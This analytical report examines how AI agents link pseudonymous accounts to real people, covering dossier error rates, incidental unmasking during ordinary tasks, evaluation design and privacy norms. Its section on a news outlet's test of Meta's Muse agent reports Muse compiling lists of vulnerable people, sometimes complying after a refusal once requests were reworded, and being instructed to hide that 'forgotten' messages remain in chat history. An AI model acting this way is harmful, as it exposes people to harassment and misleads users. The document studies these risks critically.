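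The comparison put the investigators at a disadvantage. Unlike in their normal work, they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources. They also stopped after about four hours, and another four might have raised their score, as a larger budget did for the agent. The fair comparison is therefore the cost of reaching the same score, $16 for the agent and $284 for the investigators, and it applies only to quick investigations from a desk.

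Seven people are also a small sample. Even if the 88 questions were independent, a score of 55% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The actual margin is wider, because questions about the same person tend to be easy or hard together. For example, a rare surname and a public wedding page can make a dozen answers easy to find, and one or two people like that could shift the averages. The small sample is unlikely to explain an 18-fold difference in cost, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 30.

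The share of questions answered correctly is similar to recall, and it doesn't distinguish a blank from a false answer. The difference would matter to a client, because an agent that reports two children who belong to someone else does more damage than an investigator who admits they couldn't find out whether the person has any. At its larger budget, the agent failed to answer about 19 of the 88 questions correctly, and the harm it could do depends on how many of those it left blank rather than answered falsely.

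The $16 also covers only running the agent, not building it or paying a person to check its answers, as a careful client would. A blackmailer or a government that wants leads on thousands of people may skip that check. At $100 each, dossiers on 10,000 people would cost $1 million. Doing the same work by hand would take 150 full-time investigators about a year and cost about $21.6 million, assuming 30 hours per person at $72 an hour.

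### Wrong people and false claims

Almost all the participants (97%) found at least one mistake in their dossier, but the average accuracy rating was 8.2 out of 10. SecurityLab also reports a detailed check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, which found that only about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled.

The figures fit together because the dossiers were so long. If 3% of claims are false and the errors are independent, the chance that a dossier with n claims contains at least one false claim is:

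P(at least one false claim) = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 46% in a dossier with 20 claims and 95% in one with 100. A dossier of 12,800 words could easily contain 200 claims, of which about six would be false on average, and it would almost certainly contain at least one false claim.

Most mistakes are probably trivial, such as a wrong start date for a job. But 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false claims participants assessed could have caused serious harm. If that share holds, a hypothetical dossier with 200 claims would contain about 0.8 such claims on average, and a thousand of these dossiers would contain nearly 800.

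One dossier included a false accusation that the participant had exaggerated their achievements, which the participant said could end a career. In another, the agent attributed a Facebook account to the participant's sister when a family had actually set it up for its cat. If the account had belonged to an unrelated person with a criminal record, the dossier would have listed a sister with a criminal record, based on equally weak evidence.

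Mistakes of this kind often begin with two people who share a name. Suppose 40 people in a country, including the target, have the same name, and one resident in 50 lives in the target's city. The expected number of other people in that city with the name is 39/50, or 0.78, so there is about a 55% chance of at least one. If the target's occupation is also known, and one person in 200 has that job, the expected number of namesakes with the same city and job falls to 0.004.

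The agent can use the target's occupation to rule out other people with the same name only on pages that mention it. A race result, a donation list or a court notice may give only a name and a town. Even if the agent has identified its target with certainty, it could still attribute a stranger's court case to them.

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* treats finding a scholar's own web pages as the foundation of a dossier, because those pages determine which scholar the rest of it describes. If the agent picks the wrong page, the error spreads to every publication, grant and summary. Checking for contradictions afterwards may not reveal the error, because two chemists with the same name can have compatible careers, and the agent may report them as one person.

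Matching within a fixed pool is less prone to this, because a bad comparison with one candidate doesn't change the facts about the next. In an agent's search, each conclusion can become a premise for later ones. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a photo account belongs to its target. It is 90% sure that a runner on a sports site is the same person as the photographer, 80% sure that the runner's usual routes start at home, and 80% sure which house that is. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps were right, the probability that the whole chain is right is:

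0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.52

The address is nearly as likely to be wrong as right, even though every step looked reasonable. If the dossier gives only the address, the reader can't see the uncertainty that built up over those steps.

Several facts that independently point to the same house would make a mistake less likely, since all of them would have to be wrong in the same way. But an agent looking for confirmation may mistake repeated information for independent evidence, such as when three directory sites have copied the same outdated record. The risk is greatest after the agent has settled on a candidate, because it then searches for that person's name and naturally finds pages about them.

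A long and mostly accurate dossier makes its false claims more believable. If 3% of the claims are false and a reader checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the check will usually find nothing wrong. Readers will probably check the claims that are easiest to verify instead, such as a job title or a university, and the agent is most likely to get those right.

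For example, the 200 claims in the invented dossier might consist of 180 routine facts, 1% of them false, and 20 inferences about the person's relationships, health and hidden accounts, 21% of them false. The overall error rate would still be 3%. A reader who checks only the routine facts would conclude that the dossier is 99% accurate and might then believe all 20 inferences, although about four of them are wrong.

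The participants could spot such mistakes because the dossiers were about them. An employer or landlord reading the same dossier could not, and its subject might never learn that it existed. Even a subject who found out would have trouble disproving some claims. A person can refute a wrong job title with a contract, but someone whom an agent wrongly links to a pseudonymous account has no document to show that the account isn't theirs. The real owner could prove whose it is, but only by giving up the pseudonym.

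## How an ordinary task leads to an unmasking

Lermen and colleagues, Li, and Paleka and colleagues all told their agents to identify or profile somebody. In incidental linking, the user asks for something else, and identifying someone becomes a subgoal because it would help with the task. A name helps with many tasks. Court records, professional registers and company pages are mostly organized by name, so an agent with only a handle can't make much use of them.

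### Where identity becomes a subgoal

Suppose a user asks whether an electric heater is safe. The agent finds two reports of overheating, on a forum and a review site, under different handles. If one person wrote both, there is one witness instead of two. If the agent initially thinks a fault is 20% likely and each independent report quadruples the odds, one witness raises the probability to 50% and two raise it to 80%. Identity becomes a subgoal when the agent moves from comparing the reports' claims about the heater to comparing who wrote them.

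The agent can show that one person wrote both reports by linking the accounts, without naming anyone. Showing that two people wrote them is harder, because one person can run two accounts with no visible facts in common. The most convincing evidence is the writers' real names, so an agent checking that its sources are independent has a reason to unmask both.

Judging a writer's expertise can also lead an agent to identify them. If a user asks whether to trust a forum post about combining two medicines, the agent can check the advice against published guidance. But it may check the writer's credentials instead, for example if the writer claims to be a pharmacist. The agent needs a name to check that claim in a register, so finding the name becomes a subgoal. Details that make the writer believable, such as where they work and when they qualified, also make them easier to find.

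An agent asked to brief its user on a guest before a meeting starts with the guest's name. Several people may share that name, so the agent has to identify the right one, and the guest would probably expect it to. It collects a city, a photograph and perhaps a username from a professional page. When it searches for that username elsewhere, finding the guest's other accounts becomes a subgoal. It may then find a forum where the guest writes about depression and include this in the briefing under "interests".

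When an employer asks an agent to confirm the jobs on an applicant's CV, the agent can stop once it has confirmed them. If the employer asks it to report "anything concerning", it has no such stopping point, because no search can prove that there is nothing to find. When the accounts under the applicant's own name show nothing concerning, the agent then looks for pseudonymous ones, so applicants with a clean public record may get the most intrusive search. If an agent links pseudonymous accounts to 60 of 200 applicants and is right 90% of the time, the employer will judge six applicants by someone else's posts.

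A buyer who asks about an online seller usually wants to know whether the goods will arrive, which the seller's ratings may show. When the account is too new to have ratings, identifying the seller becomes a subgoal. Fraudsters can open a new account after each fraud, so the agent looks for earlier accounts with the same owner. This link is closer to what the user needs than the others, and a buyer who loses money may also need a name to sue. But many new accounts belong to people selling a few things from home who would rather not tell strangers who they are.

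Businesses also use agents to "enrich" customer lists, which means filling in missing details. Suppose a list contains 5,000 email addresses and handles, and the user wants to know which industry each customer works in. The agent looks for each customer's employer, and to find that, it tries to work out who the customer is, although the user never asked for names. If it identifies 2,000 customers with 90% precision, it gives 200 of them somebody else's identity. Hardly anyone reads 5,000 rows closely, so the user may never notice the mistakes or the unmaskings.

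An agent trained to be thorough is likely to take these extra steps, since they require little effort and can make an answer look better supported.

### Four places where harm can occur

In the invented software library case, the agent linked the maintainer's repository account to a forum account and then to a staff page. That link could harm the maintainer if it appears in the agent's search queries, reasoning, answer or stored memory.

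A search query that contains both the maintainer's handle and a possible real name reveals the suspected link to whoever runs the search engine. Anyone who later obtains the search logs could see it too. The agent sends such queries before it knows whether its guess is right, so they may also connect the handle to people who have nothing to do with it.

An agent can disclose possible links between accounts and people even when it abstains from naming an owner. Suppose it tests three candidates for each of 70 accounts, using queries that pair the handle with the candidate's name, and fails to identify any of the owners. It has still sent 210 pairings to the search provider, and at least 140 of them are wrong because each account has only one owner. The agent's answers don't show these queries, so someone who read only the answers would think the 70 abstentions were harmless.

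The reasoning is the text in which the agent works out what to do next. Depending on the product, the user may see some of it, and the agent's developer may keep it to find faults. It can contain guesses that the agent later dropped, so a person who finds a name in a log may not read far enough to learn that the agent ruled it out.

The agent's reasoning can also affect its answer even when the answer doesn't include a name. If the agent has read about the maintainer's divorce, it might warn the user that the library "may lose its maintainer soon". The user would then choose another library because of something the maintainer wrote under a different pseudonym, and neither of them would know the reason.

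The easiest harm to see comes from the answer, which the user can forward or paste into a company document that the maintainer's colleagues read. Leaving out the name doesn't always help, because a description like "the only programmer at a small firm in the maintainer's home town" may be enough for a reader to find it with one search.

Agents sometimes disclose personal details during tasks that don't involve investigating anyone. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who told Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, Muse accepted a bad price and gave his home address to the buyer, who drove half an hour to collect the keyboard and left without it because Muse hadn't told the seller that anyone was coming. The buyer didn't need the address until the seller had agreed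 to the sale and the visit.

The article also says that Muse reportedly read a technology columnist's messages without explicit permission. The keyboard case is an example of excess disclosure, in which an agent passes on more than the task requires. Reading the messages would be excess collection, in which an agent gathers more than the task requires. Both complaints came from Muse's users, but messages also include text written by other people, who had given Muse no permission.

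Many agents keep notes so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and these notes can preserve a link after the task ends. If the agent records that the library's maintainer is a particular person, it could use that note months later, when the user asks about job applicants and that person is one of them. The note may also omit how uncertain the link was, so an agent that was 60% sure in March could treat the link as a fact in June.

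Other people may also be able to access stored records. SecurityLab reports that an outside researcher found a flaw in September 2026 that could have given an attacker access to another user's Muse environment, including emails and files. In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that sensitive chat logs were open to the public and that finding them took no hacking skill. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a chain of flaws that an attacker could exploit with a single malicious web page. These reports are about users' own data, but a link between a pseudonym and a name would be just as exposed if it were in the same chats or files.

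An agent that makes a link and then keeps quiet about it prevents only some of this harm.

| Place | Who could learn of the link | Effect of leaving the name out of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | The search provider and anyone who obtains its logs | None, because the agent has already sent the queries |
| Reasoning | The provider or developer, and sometimes the user | None, because the name is still in the trajectory |
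| Answer | The user and anyone who receives a copy | Removes the name, though other details may still lead to it |
| Stored memory | The user in later conversations, and anyone who gains access | None, unless the agent also leaves the link out of its notes |

A provider can delete an agent's reasoning and memory if it controls every copy, but it usually can't recall a query it sent to another company. So the only complete protection against harm from queries is for the agent not to test the link.

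### Hunterbrook's test of Muse

In autumn 2026, Hunterbrook, a news outlet affiliated with an investment fund, published a test of how readily Muse would find and identify people. Hunterbrook disclosed a short position in Meta, so it stood to gain if Meta's share price fell. This gave it a financial reason to look for damaging results and emphasize the worst ones. The examples may therefore not be typical, though that doesn't make them false.

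SecurityLab reports that the journalists spent two days asking Muse to find members of various groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender public school teachers, election workers, Iranian dissidents, immigration agents, serving US Navy sailors, and military families about to move. They asked for women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. They also asked about protesters, supporters of Israel or Palestine, and music accounts linked to particular gangs.

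Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request. It drew on posts, comments, replies, profile descriptions and short videos from Meta's platforms Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It also used people's current and former usernames, so it could still find someone who had changed their username to leave an old identity behind. Sometimes it added information from the wider web and gave a person's full name or employer.

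The journalists separately tested whether Muse could identify the owners of obscure and pseudonymous accounts. In one case, it named a person whom news organizations had not identified because of fears of harassment. In another, it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It also matched a private Instagram profile to a real person, using the username and information from the open web. Setting a profile to private hides its posts but doesn't stop an agent from searching for the username elsewhere.

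These cases show that Muse could make such links, but not how often the links are correct. Its lists of group members can also include people who only mentioned the group. If Muse lists 50 supposed immigration agents and 40 of them are agents, the other ten face the same threats. Some may have been listed only because they argued about immigration online.

According to SecurityLab, Hunterbrook considered the results especially important because Muse can search the content of Meta's own platforms. Meta offers no general tool that lets outside assistants search Facebook and Instagram posts in the same way. Comments scattered across those platforms therefore remained somewhat hard to find even after web agents became common, but Muse made them much easier for its users to find.

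Muse sometimes refused to make a list because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but then complied when the journalists repeated or slightly reworded the request. It also suggested further ways to find members of the group. Muse gave this help even though Meta's terms prohibit using its AI services for surveillance or to violate people's privacy.

All of these requests were intrusive. The journalists asked Muse to find people, often people in danger, so the test is evidence of what Muse can do and how weak its restraints were. It is much weaker evidence that Muse links accounts to people incidentally. The nearest examples are the cases where Muse added a name or an employer to an account on a list, but asking for the accounts of undocumented immigrants is already close to asking who they are.

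If a small change in wording can decide whether an agent refuses, the agent is probably reacting more to how the request sounds than to what the search will reveal. Such an agent would have no reason to stop if an ordinary, harmless-sounding question about a heater or a software library led it to search for a person.

Meta built protections into Muse. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a separate computer environment in Meta's cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors Muse's internet access and is supposed to ask for permission before sensitive actions. SecurityLab points out that these measures mainly protect the user's data and control what Muse does on the user's behalf. The people on Hunterbrook's lists had not used Muse or agreed to let it combine their posts, and a permission request would have gone to the person searching for them.

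### Muse's memory of people who never used it

Hunterbrook had to ask Muse to find people, but Muse also collects information about its users' friends, relatives and colleagues without being asked. According to a WIRED report summarized in a later SecurityLab article, Muse's internal instructions direct it to create a page for each person in the user's life. The process runs about once an hour. A page may begin with a few facts, and Muse later adds the person's home, job, important dates, interests and shared history with the user. The page can also include a recent quarrel or a joint financial goal.

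Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) gives much the same account, but it also relies on WIRED, so it isn't independent evidence. TIME analyzed the instructions itself for *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) and also found hourly updates on people the user had mentioned in chats or who appeared in messages and emails Muse had read. The pages record how people met, what they disagree about, and "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group.

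A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful. Someone who asks Muse to plan a birthday dinner may well want it to know which guests aren't speaking to each other. But a user who connects an email account doesn't choose each fact it reveals about their correspondents, who have no say in what is shared.

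To keep one page per person, Muse must also decide which pieces of information are about the same person. SecurityLab reports that the pages can draw on what the user shares, connected services and public information. Suppose a user chats with someone who uses a handle in an online game and also emails that person under their real name, perhaps without knowing that they are the same person. If Muse puts the handle and the real name on one page, it has deanonymized the handle simply by organizing information. Neither TIME nor SecurityLab reports such a case. The instructions describe what Muse should do, so they don't show how often it links a pseudonym to a name.

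Under the instructions, Muse must also rely on available evidence and not fill gaps with guesses. This should prevent some false links, but it doesn't prevent true ones, which are more dangerous for someone who depends on a pseudonym.

People who appear in another person's Muse have little control over it. Users can disconnect services and delete memories, but the people described on the pages can't. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, says there is no way to opt out, whether or not somebody uses Muse. Avoiding it in practice would mean avoiding everyone who does. If one person in 100 used Muse and its users were spread evenly, somebody who regularly writes to 100 people would have a 63% chance of writing to at least one user:

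P(at least one user) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

That person would also have to find out which of the 100 people used Muse before asking anyone to delete a page.

TIME reports that even when users ask Muse to forget something, this doesn't necessarily erase the message in which they shared it. Muse's instructions also tell it not to point out that the original messages may still be visible in the chat. A user who asks Muse to forget a friend's secret could therefore reasonably believe it is gone while it is still in the chat history.

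Meta says it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents. The instructions do direct Muse agents to pass on general lessons, such as when reminders work best, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't share them directly between users' virtual machines. It also plans to offer encryption that would prevent it from reading a user's Muse data, but this was not yet available in early October 2026. Encryption would protect the pages from Meta and some attackers, but it wouldn't protect a person from the user whose Muse keeps the page, who may be that person's former partner or employer.

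### How to measure incidental linking

The reports about Muse consist of individual cases and descriptions of its instructions. Like the studies of deliberate deanonymization, they don't establish how often an agent doing an ordinary task links a pseudonymous account to a real person without being asked.

A direct test would give agents harmless tasks that naturally involve a pseudonymous writer, such as deciding whether two product reviews are independent, judging a forum post about medicines, or assessing a software library. The researchers would write each task so that a good answer doesn't require knowing anyone's identity, but would leave enough clues online for a capable agent to find it. The request would never mention identity.

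The writers could be volunteers. Their accounts would be realistic, and they could confirm or reject any link. But an agent searching the live web would send a search provider their handles, together with the names of other people it suspected, who would not have agreed to the test. The researchers could avoid this by inventing the writers and putting their accounts, staff pages and old forum posts into a closed copy of part of the web. No real person would be at risk, and the researchers would know every correct link. However, invented clues may fit together too neatly, which would make the links easier to find than real ones. A small test with volunteers, confined to saved copies of web pages, could show how large this effect is.

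Researchers would need to score each run at all four places where harm can occur. The results in this table are invented.

| Place | What counts as a link | Runs with a link, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | A query that pairs the account with a possible name, employer or second account | 140 |
| Reasoning | A statement or guess about who owns the account or which other accounts they own | 180 |
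| Answer | The owner's name, a second account, or details that would lead a reader to either | 30 |
| Stored memory | A note that records the link | 90 |
| At least one place | Any of the above | 200 |

Scoring only the answers would give a rate of 3%, although the agent made or tested a link in 20% of runs. The reasoning score could still be too low, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. The researchers could detect a hidden influence by running the same task with the second account removed from the closed web. If the agent's view of the software library improves once the posts about the divorce are gone, the link was affecting its answer. They could check memory by opening a new conversation and asking a harmless question to which the stored link is relevant.

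An evaluation should count correct and incorrect links separately, because they harm different people. Some of the invented writers should have no trace under their real names, so that any name the agent proposes for them is wrong. The names in the agent's queries will probably be correct less often than those in its answers, because agents use queries to test guesses.

The test should also measure what the agent can do when somebody asks. Without that figure, an agent that is bad at finding people would look restrained. A simple ratio separates ability from restraint:

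unprompted share = linking rate on ordinary tasks / linking rate when asked directly

Suppose agent A identifies 60% of the writers when asked and 12% during ordinary tasks, for a ratio of 0.2. Agent B identifies 20% when asked and 10% during ordinary tasks, for a ratio of 0.5. Agent A exposes slightly more people during ordinary tasks, but agent B makes half of the links it is capable of without being asked. If an upgrade made agent B as capable as agent A and its ratio stayed the same, it would expose 30% of the writers during ordinary tasks. The researchers would have to avoid counting refusals of direct requests as inability, for example by testing a version of the model without safeguards.

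Detecting rare links takes many runs. If an agent links no accounts in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zero links in 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. For a product that handles a million such tasks a day, 1% would mean 10,000 links a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a link. Those runs would need to cover many different writers, because repeated runs on the same few accounts provide little evidence about other people.

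The researchers should also score the quality of the answers, since an agent that refused every question about a forum post would never link anyone. They would have to decide beforehand which links a task needs. That is easy for the software library, where the release history answers the question. It is harder for the new seller, where one reviewer may think the buyer needed to know about an earlier account with a record of fraud, and another may think a warning about the lack of ratings would have been enough.

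## What an agent should do with a link it could make

Judging whether an agent should have made a link requires a standard for the fair use of other people's information. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which researchers now use to test AI agents, provides one. Under the theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it.

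*Contextual integrity* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness loses no privacy, but privacy is violated if an advertising network receives the same diagnosis. The theory therefore considers where a fact goes and on what terms, rather than dividing facts into public and private ones.

### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality, consent, a sale or a court order. Changing any of these five elements can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

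In the software library example, all five change between the maintainer's forum post and the agent's answer.

| Parameter | The forum post about the divorce | The agent's answer about the library |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The maintainer | The agent |
| Recipient | People who share a hobby | A company choosing software |
| Subject | Somebody whom readers know by a handle | A named employee of a small firm |
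| Type of information | A personal trouble | A supplier's name and employer, and where to read about the divorce |
| Condition | Readers know the writer only by the handle | None that the maintainer accepted |

The release dates in the same answer don't cause this problem, because the maintainer published them for people deciding whether to use the library, and the agent gave them to someone making that decision.

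The agent's search queries and stored notes are separate flows of information, and each should be judged separately. For instance, a user who later reads a stored note while hiring staff receives it as an employer, who has a different claim to information than a customer does.

The theory is harder to apply to the link itself. Nobody ever shared the fact that the maintainer owns both accounts, so it has no original setting with its own norms. The best available guide is how the maintainer treated the two accounts. The maintainer used the same handle for both, which made them easy to connect, but never mentioned the library on the forum or the forum on the repository, so the shared handle looks more like habit than an attempt to announce the link.

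People also disagree about the norms of an open forum. Some members treat posts as pub conversation and others as publication, and most forums developed their customs before any software could read every post. Nissenbaum's theory starts from existing norms but allows a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A forum about medicines might give safer advice if agents checked which members really were pharmacists, but the pharmacists might leave as a result. Applying the theory carefully would clarify a disagreement about that case but might not resolve it.

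### Public information and the aggregation argument

The simplest defence of the agent is that it read only public pages. The maintainer chose to write on an open forum, and the firm chose to publish a staff list. A person who read both and noticed the match would have done nothing wrong, so it seems odd to forbid software from making the same match. A ban on combining public facts would also rule out biography, much of journalism and most checks on business partners.

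The reply is the aggregation argument, that facts can reveal much more together than separately. The law professor Daniel Solove applies it to AI in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), where he retells a 2012 news story about the retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers by their purchases of things like unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The customers knew that Target had a record of their purchases but had no idea that they were disclosing a pregnancy, so agreeing to the record could not count as agreeing to the inference.

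The problem with consent is much the same as in the Target case, although Target used its own sales records and the agent used pages that anyone could open. The maintainer agreed to tell forum readers about a home town and a first job, but not who was writing. People can't easily foresee what such details will reveal in combination. A writer with 200 posts who adds one more creates 200 new pairs of posts, any of which might reveal something that neither post reveals alone. Posts can also be combined with staff pages and other people's photographs. Solove adds that AI finds patterns people don't expect, so they can't know in advance what they are giving away.

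Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 ruling in which the European Union's highest court accepted a version of this argument and ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice was public, but the court recognised that a search engine can interfere with privacy by bringing public facts together. Lin, Pi and colleagues built an agent that compiles profiles from a name. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, they similarly concluded that the main privacy risk was the easy collection of scattered public facts in one place, rather than the discovery of secrets.

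Both arguments go too far if taken literally. If an agent were always allowed to use public facts, it could tell a violent former partner which gym someone visits, when, and by which route, as long as each detail came from a public page. An agent that treated every combination of facts as a harm could not assess the library, because judging whether it is well maintained requires combining dozens of release dates and replies to bug reports. Those dates also reveal something about the maintainer's working hours.

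The two arguments are easier to reconcile if an agent may combine facts unless doing so tells the recipient something about a person that the person kept separate and the recipient has no good claim to know. The company has a good claim to know whether the library is likely to receive security fixes, but no claim to know about the divorce, even if the divorce makes the next release less likely.

Solove thinks it has become nearly impossible to say which data are sensitive, because AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. An agent that avoided only sensitive information would still use a handle, a home town or a staff page, and it would already have made the link by the time it reached the posts about the divorce. A useful rule for agents therefore has to cover the act of linking as well as the facts that the link reveals.

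### Four possible norms

An agent could follow several such rules. They differ in how much they leave to the agent's judgment.

| Norm | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all identification | Answers based on what an account has done, such as the library's release history | Every link, including one that the account's owner wants |
| Identify only when the task requires it | Working out which of several people with the same name the user is about to meet | Looking into the library's maintainer, because the release history answers the question |
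| Report only links that the owner has stated openly | Giving the maintainer's name if it is on the repository profile | Any link that the agent would have to infer |
| Ask the user for a purpose | Identification for a reason that the agent accepts | Identification for a user who gives a bad reason or none |

Blanket refusal gives pseudonyms the most protection, but it also blocks a lot of harmless work, such as telling a reader which novelist writes under a famous pen name. Lin and colleagues profiled only consenting members of their own team, yet Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research tool often refused to compile profiles directly. The team got its profiles anyway by building its own system, so refusals by the main commercial assistants stop casual users more reliably than skilled ones.

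A refusal can also reveal the answer. If an agent reports "no match" when it finds nobody but declines to answer when it finds somebody, a user who asks whether a colleague runs a certain account will take the refusal as a yes. To avoid this, the agent has to refuse such requests before it searches.

Allowing identification only when the task requires it is too weak a rule, because a thorough agent can conclude that almost any task requires it. In the case of the overheating heater, knowing whether two reports came from one person or two changed the estimated chance of a fault from 50% to 80%, a large enough difference that the agent could call the link necessary. But it could also look for a recall notice or a laboratory test, which would answer the user's question better and expose nobody. The rule should therefore also require that no less intrusive source would do. Even then, a user can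 get around it by making identification the task, as in "find out who runs this account".

A rule of reporting only the links that account owners have stated openly is much easier to apply. The agent doesn't have to weigh anything, and because it never tests a suspected link, it sends no revealing queries. It still has to decide what counts as a statement. A shared handle shouldn't count, because two strangers can choose the same one. A profile that merely claims to belong to somebody well known shouldn't count either. An owner may also have withdrawn a statement that survives in an old copy of the page.

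Where the owner made the statement matters too. Suppose the maintainer had written on the hobby forum, "I also look after a small software library," and named it. An agent that told a library user about the forum account would be revealing a link that the maintainer had shared only on the forum. The safest version of the rule covers only statements made on the account the user is asking about.

A more serious problem is that fraudsters don't disclose their other accounts, so the rule protects people with something to hide at least as well as it protects everyone else.

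Asking the user for a purpose doesn't reliably separate good reasons from bad ones, because anybody can type a good reason. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to identify a private person, and 50 of them intend harm. If the question puts off 10% of the honest users and 20% of the dangerous ones, 855 honest and 40 dangerous users remain. The dangerous share falls from 5% to about 4.5%, and 95 honest people leave without help. To be worth much by itself, the question would have to put off a far larger share of dangerous users than of honest ones. It does leave a record of what the user claimed, which could matter if somebody is later hurt.

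Asking why the user wants a name makes even less sense when nobody has asked for one. If an agent interrupts a software comparison to ask why the user might want to know the maintainer's identity, it reveals that it can find out. If the agent is working through 5,000 customer records overnight, nobody is there to answer.

When nobody has asked for a link, the best default is to report only what the account's owner has stated openly on that account. The user loses little because they asked for something else. In a software comparison, for example, a project's maintainer then doesn't have to depend on the agent's opinion of what the comparison requires. If the agent comes across a link without looking for it, it can leave the link out of the rest of its work. It can also usually deal with a doubtful source without identifying anyone, for instance by giving an unverified review less weight and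 telling the user why.

### When the user asks for a name

There is less agreement about direct requests. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues asked participants in their study of dossiers what AI assistants should do when someone wants a profile of a person. Of those who answered, 42% thought the assistant should usually refuse and 14% thought it should usually help.

The answers may not reflect public opinion. People who volunteer to be investigated probably worry less about privacy than most, which would make support for refusal too low. But many of them had just read a dossier that surprised them, which could have raised that support. The question was also about profiling on request, so the answers don't show what participants thought of an agent that identifies somebody while doing another job.

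The 14% have a real case. Some people use pseudonyms to cheat, threaten or deceive others, and an agent that never identifies anyone leaves their victims to manage alone. This is harder on somebody who has lost $200 to a dishonest seller than on a company with a grievance, which can pay investigators hundreds of dollars per person. Paleka and colleagues' agent matched the investigators' score for $16. At that price, people who could never have afforded an investigator might have their first chance to hold anyone to account.

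The people whom victims are trying to escape can spend the same $16. An agent is also most likely to find people who have been careless with personal details, and those people may have done nothing wrong. A habitual fraudster has more reason to hide such details than a nurse who keeps bees. The case for unmasking someone therefore depends on who is asking, what they need and what else would help them.

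*Searching for oneself.* A person who writes under a pseudonym may want to know how easily a stranger could unmask them. This is the least objectionable request, because the subject has consented and can use the answer to remove old posts. But a user can easily lie about owning the account. Giving the agent both the account and the name doesn't prove ownership, since a suspicious employer could supply both and ask how well they fit. The user should first have to show control of the account, as many services already require before changing account settings. An agent that starts from a name needs similar proof that the user is that person. Refusing all such requests would deny a useful warning even to users who have provided proof.

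*Fraud and impersonation.* Buyers who want to avoid a dishonest seller usually need a warning more than a name. An agent could tell them that a new account resembles an older one with complaints against it, which links the accounts without identifying anybody. These warnings have to be accurate, though. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new sellers are returning fraudsters, and the agent recognises 40 of them but also flags 2% of the honest sellers. It then warns buyers about 59 sellers, 19 of them honest. A marketplace could check the warnings against payment records before acting on them, which an individual buyer cannot do.

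Once a buyer has lost money, the seller's name becomes more useful, but the marketplace or the police can usually establish it more reliably than an agent can guess it. Someone whose name and photographs appear on a fake profile needs even less from the agent, because they have to prove who they are to get the profile removed, and it makes little difference who the impostor is.

*Undisclosed conflicts of interest.* Suppose the most enthusiastic review of a heater comes from an employee of its manufacturer. Readers rely on reviews being independent, so they need to know about the employment, which the pseudonym hides. Under contextual integrity, disclosing it would restore the norms of the setting, but this justifies disclosing only the employment. The agent could report that the reviewer appears to work for the manufacturer and leave out the name, the home town and everything the person has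 written elsewhere. If the firm has only four employees, even this could identify the reviewer, and it may be better to say only that the review might not be independent.

The agent can't find a reviewer's conflict of interest without investigating the reviewer. If it checks 100 enthusiastic reviewers and finds three employees, it has also intruded on the privacy of 97 other people. A specific reason for suspicion, such as several reviews with the same unusual wording, would justify checking those accounts but not the rest.

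Someone who receives death threats from an unknown account perhaps has the strongest claim to know who is behind it. With a name, they could avoid that person or apply for a protective order, and the police may be slow to act. But if the agent's precision is 90%, one in ten of the people it names is innocent, and a frightened user may confront that person or publish the accusation. The agent can help the user preserve the messages, write a clear report, and reach emergency services if the danger is immediate. The police can obtain account records from the platform, which are better evidence than a match between writing styles.

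Some users will have contacted the police and heard nothing for weeks. Refusing to help them does real harm, even if the agent refers them elsewhere. An agent that does help them should at least present the evidence for and against each possibility, and say plainly when it isn't enough to accuse anybody.

*Journalism about powerful people.* If a minister secretly runs an account that attacks political opponents, the public has a claim to know, because the posts bear on how the minister uses public office. The claim doesn't extend to an account where the same minister discusses an illness. So an agent has to consider both whether the subject is a public figure and whether the account has anything to do with that person's power.

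Requests to unmask the powerful can look much like requests to unmask their critics. A company trying to identify an employee who leaks safety records and a reporter investigating a covert lobbying campaign might both describe their target as "an influential anonymous account spreading damaging claims". An agent can't reliably tell the two requests apart, and a press card in a file is weak evidence that the user is a reporter. But a reporter at a news organization will normally check a lead, ask the subject for comment and answer publicly for a mistake, so it is reasonable for the agent to help a reporter with leads and evidence, as long as it doesn't present a guess as a finding.

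A stalker may give the agent a plausible story. Suppose a user writes that his sister stopped answering messages a month ago, that the family is frightened, and that she probably still posts somewhere under another name. The user could be a worried brother or a former partner she moved away from. Further questions won't do much to help the agent tell which, because a former partner would also know her birthday, her friends and her dog's name.

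Whether the agent should search depends partly on how much an honest user would gain from it. If p is the share of such users who are dangerous, b is the benefit to an honest user and h is the harm when a dangerous user succeeds, searching does more good than harm on average only if:

(1 − p) × b > p × h

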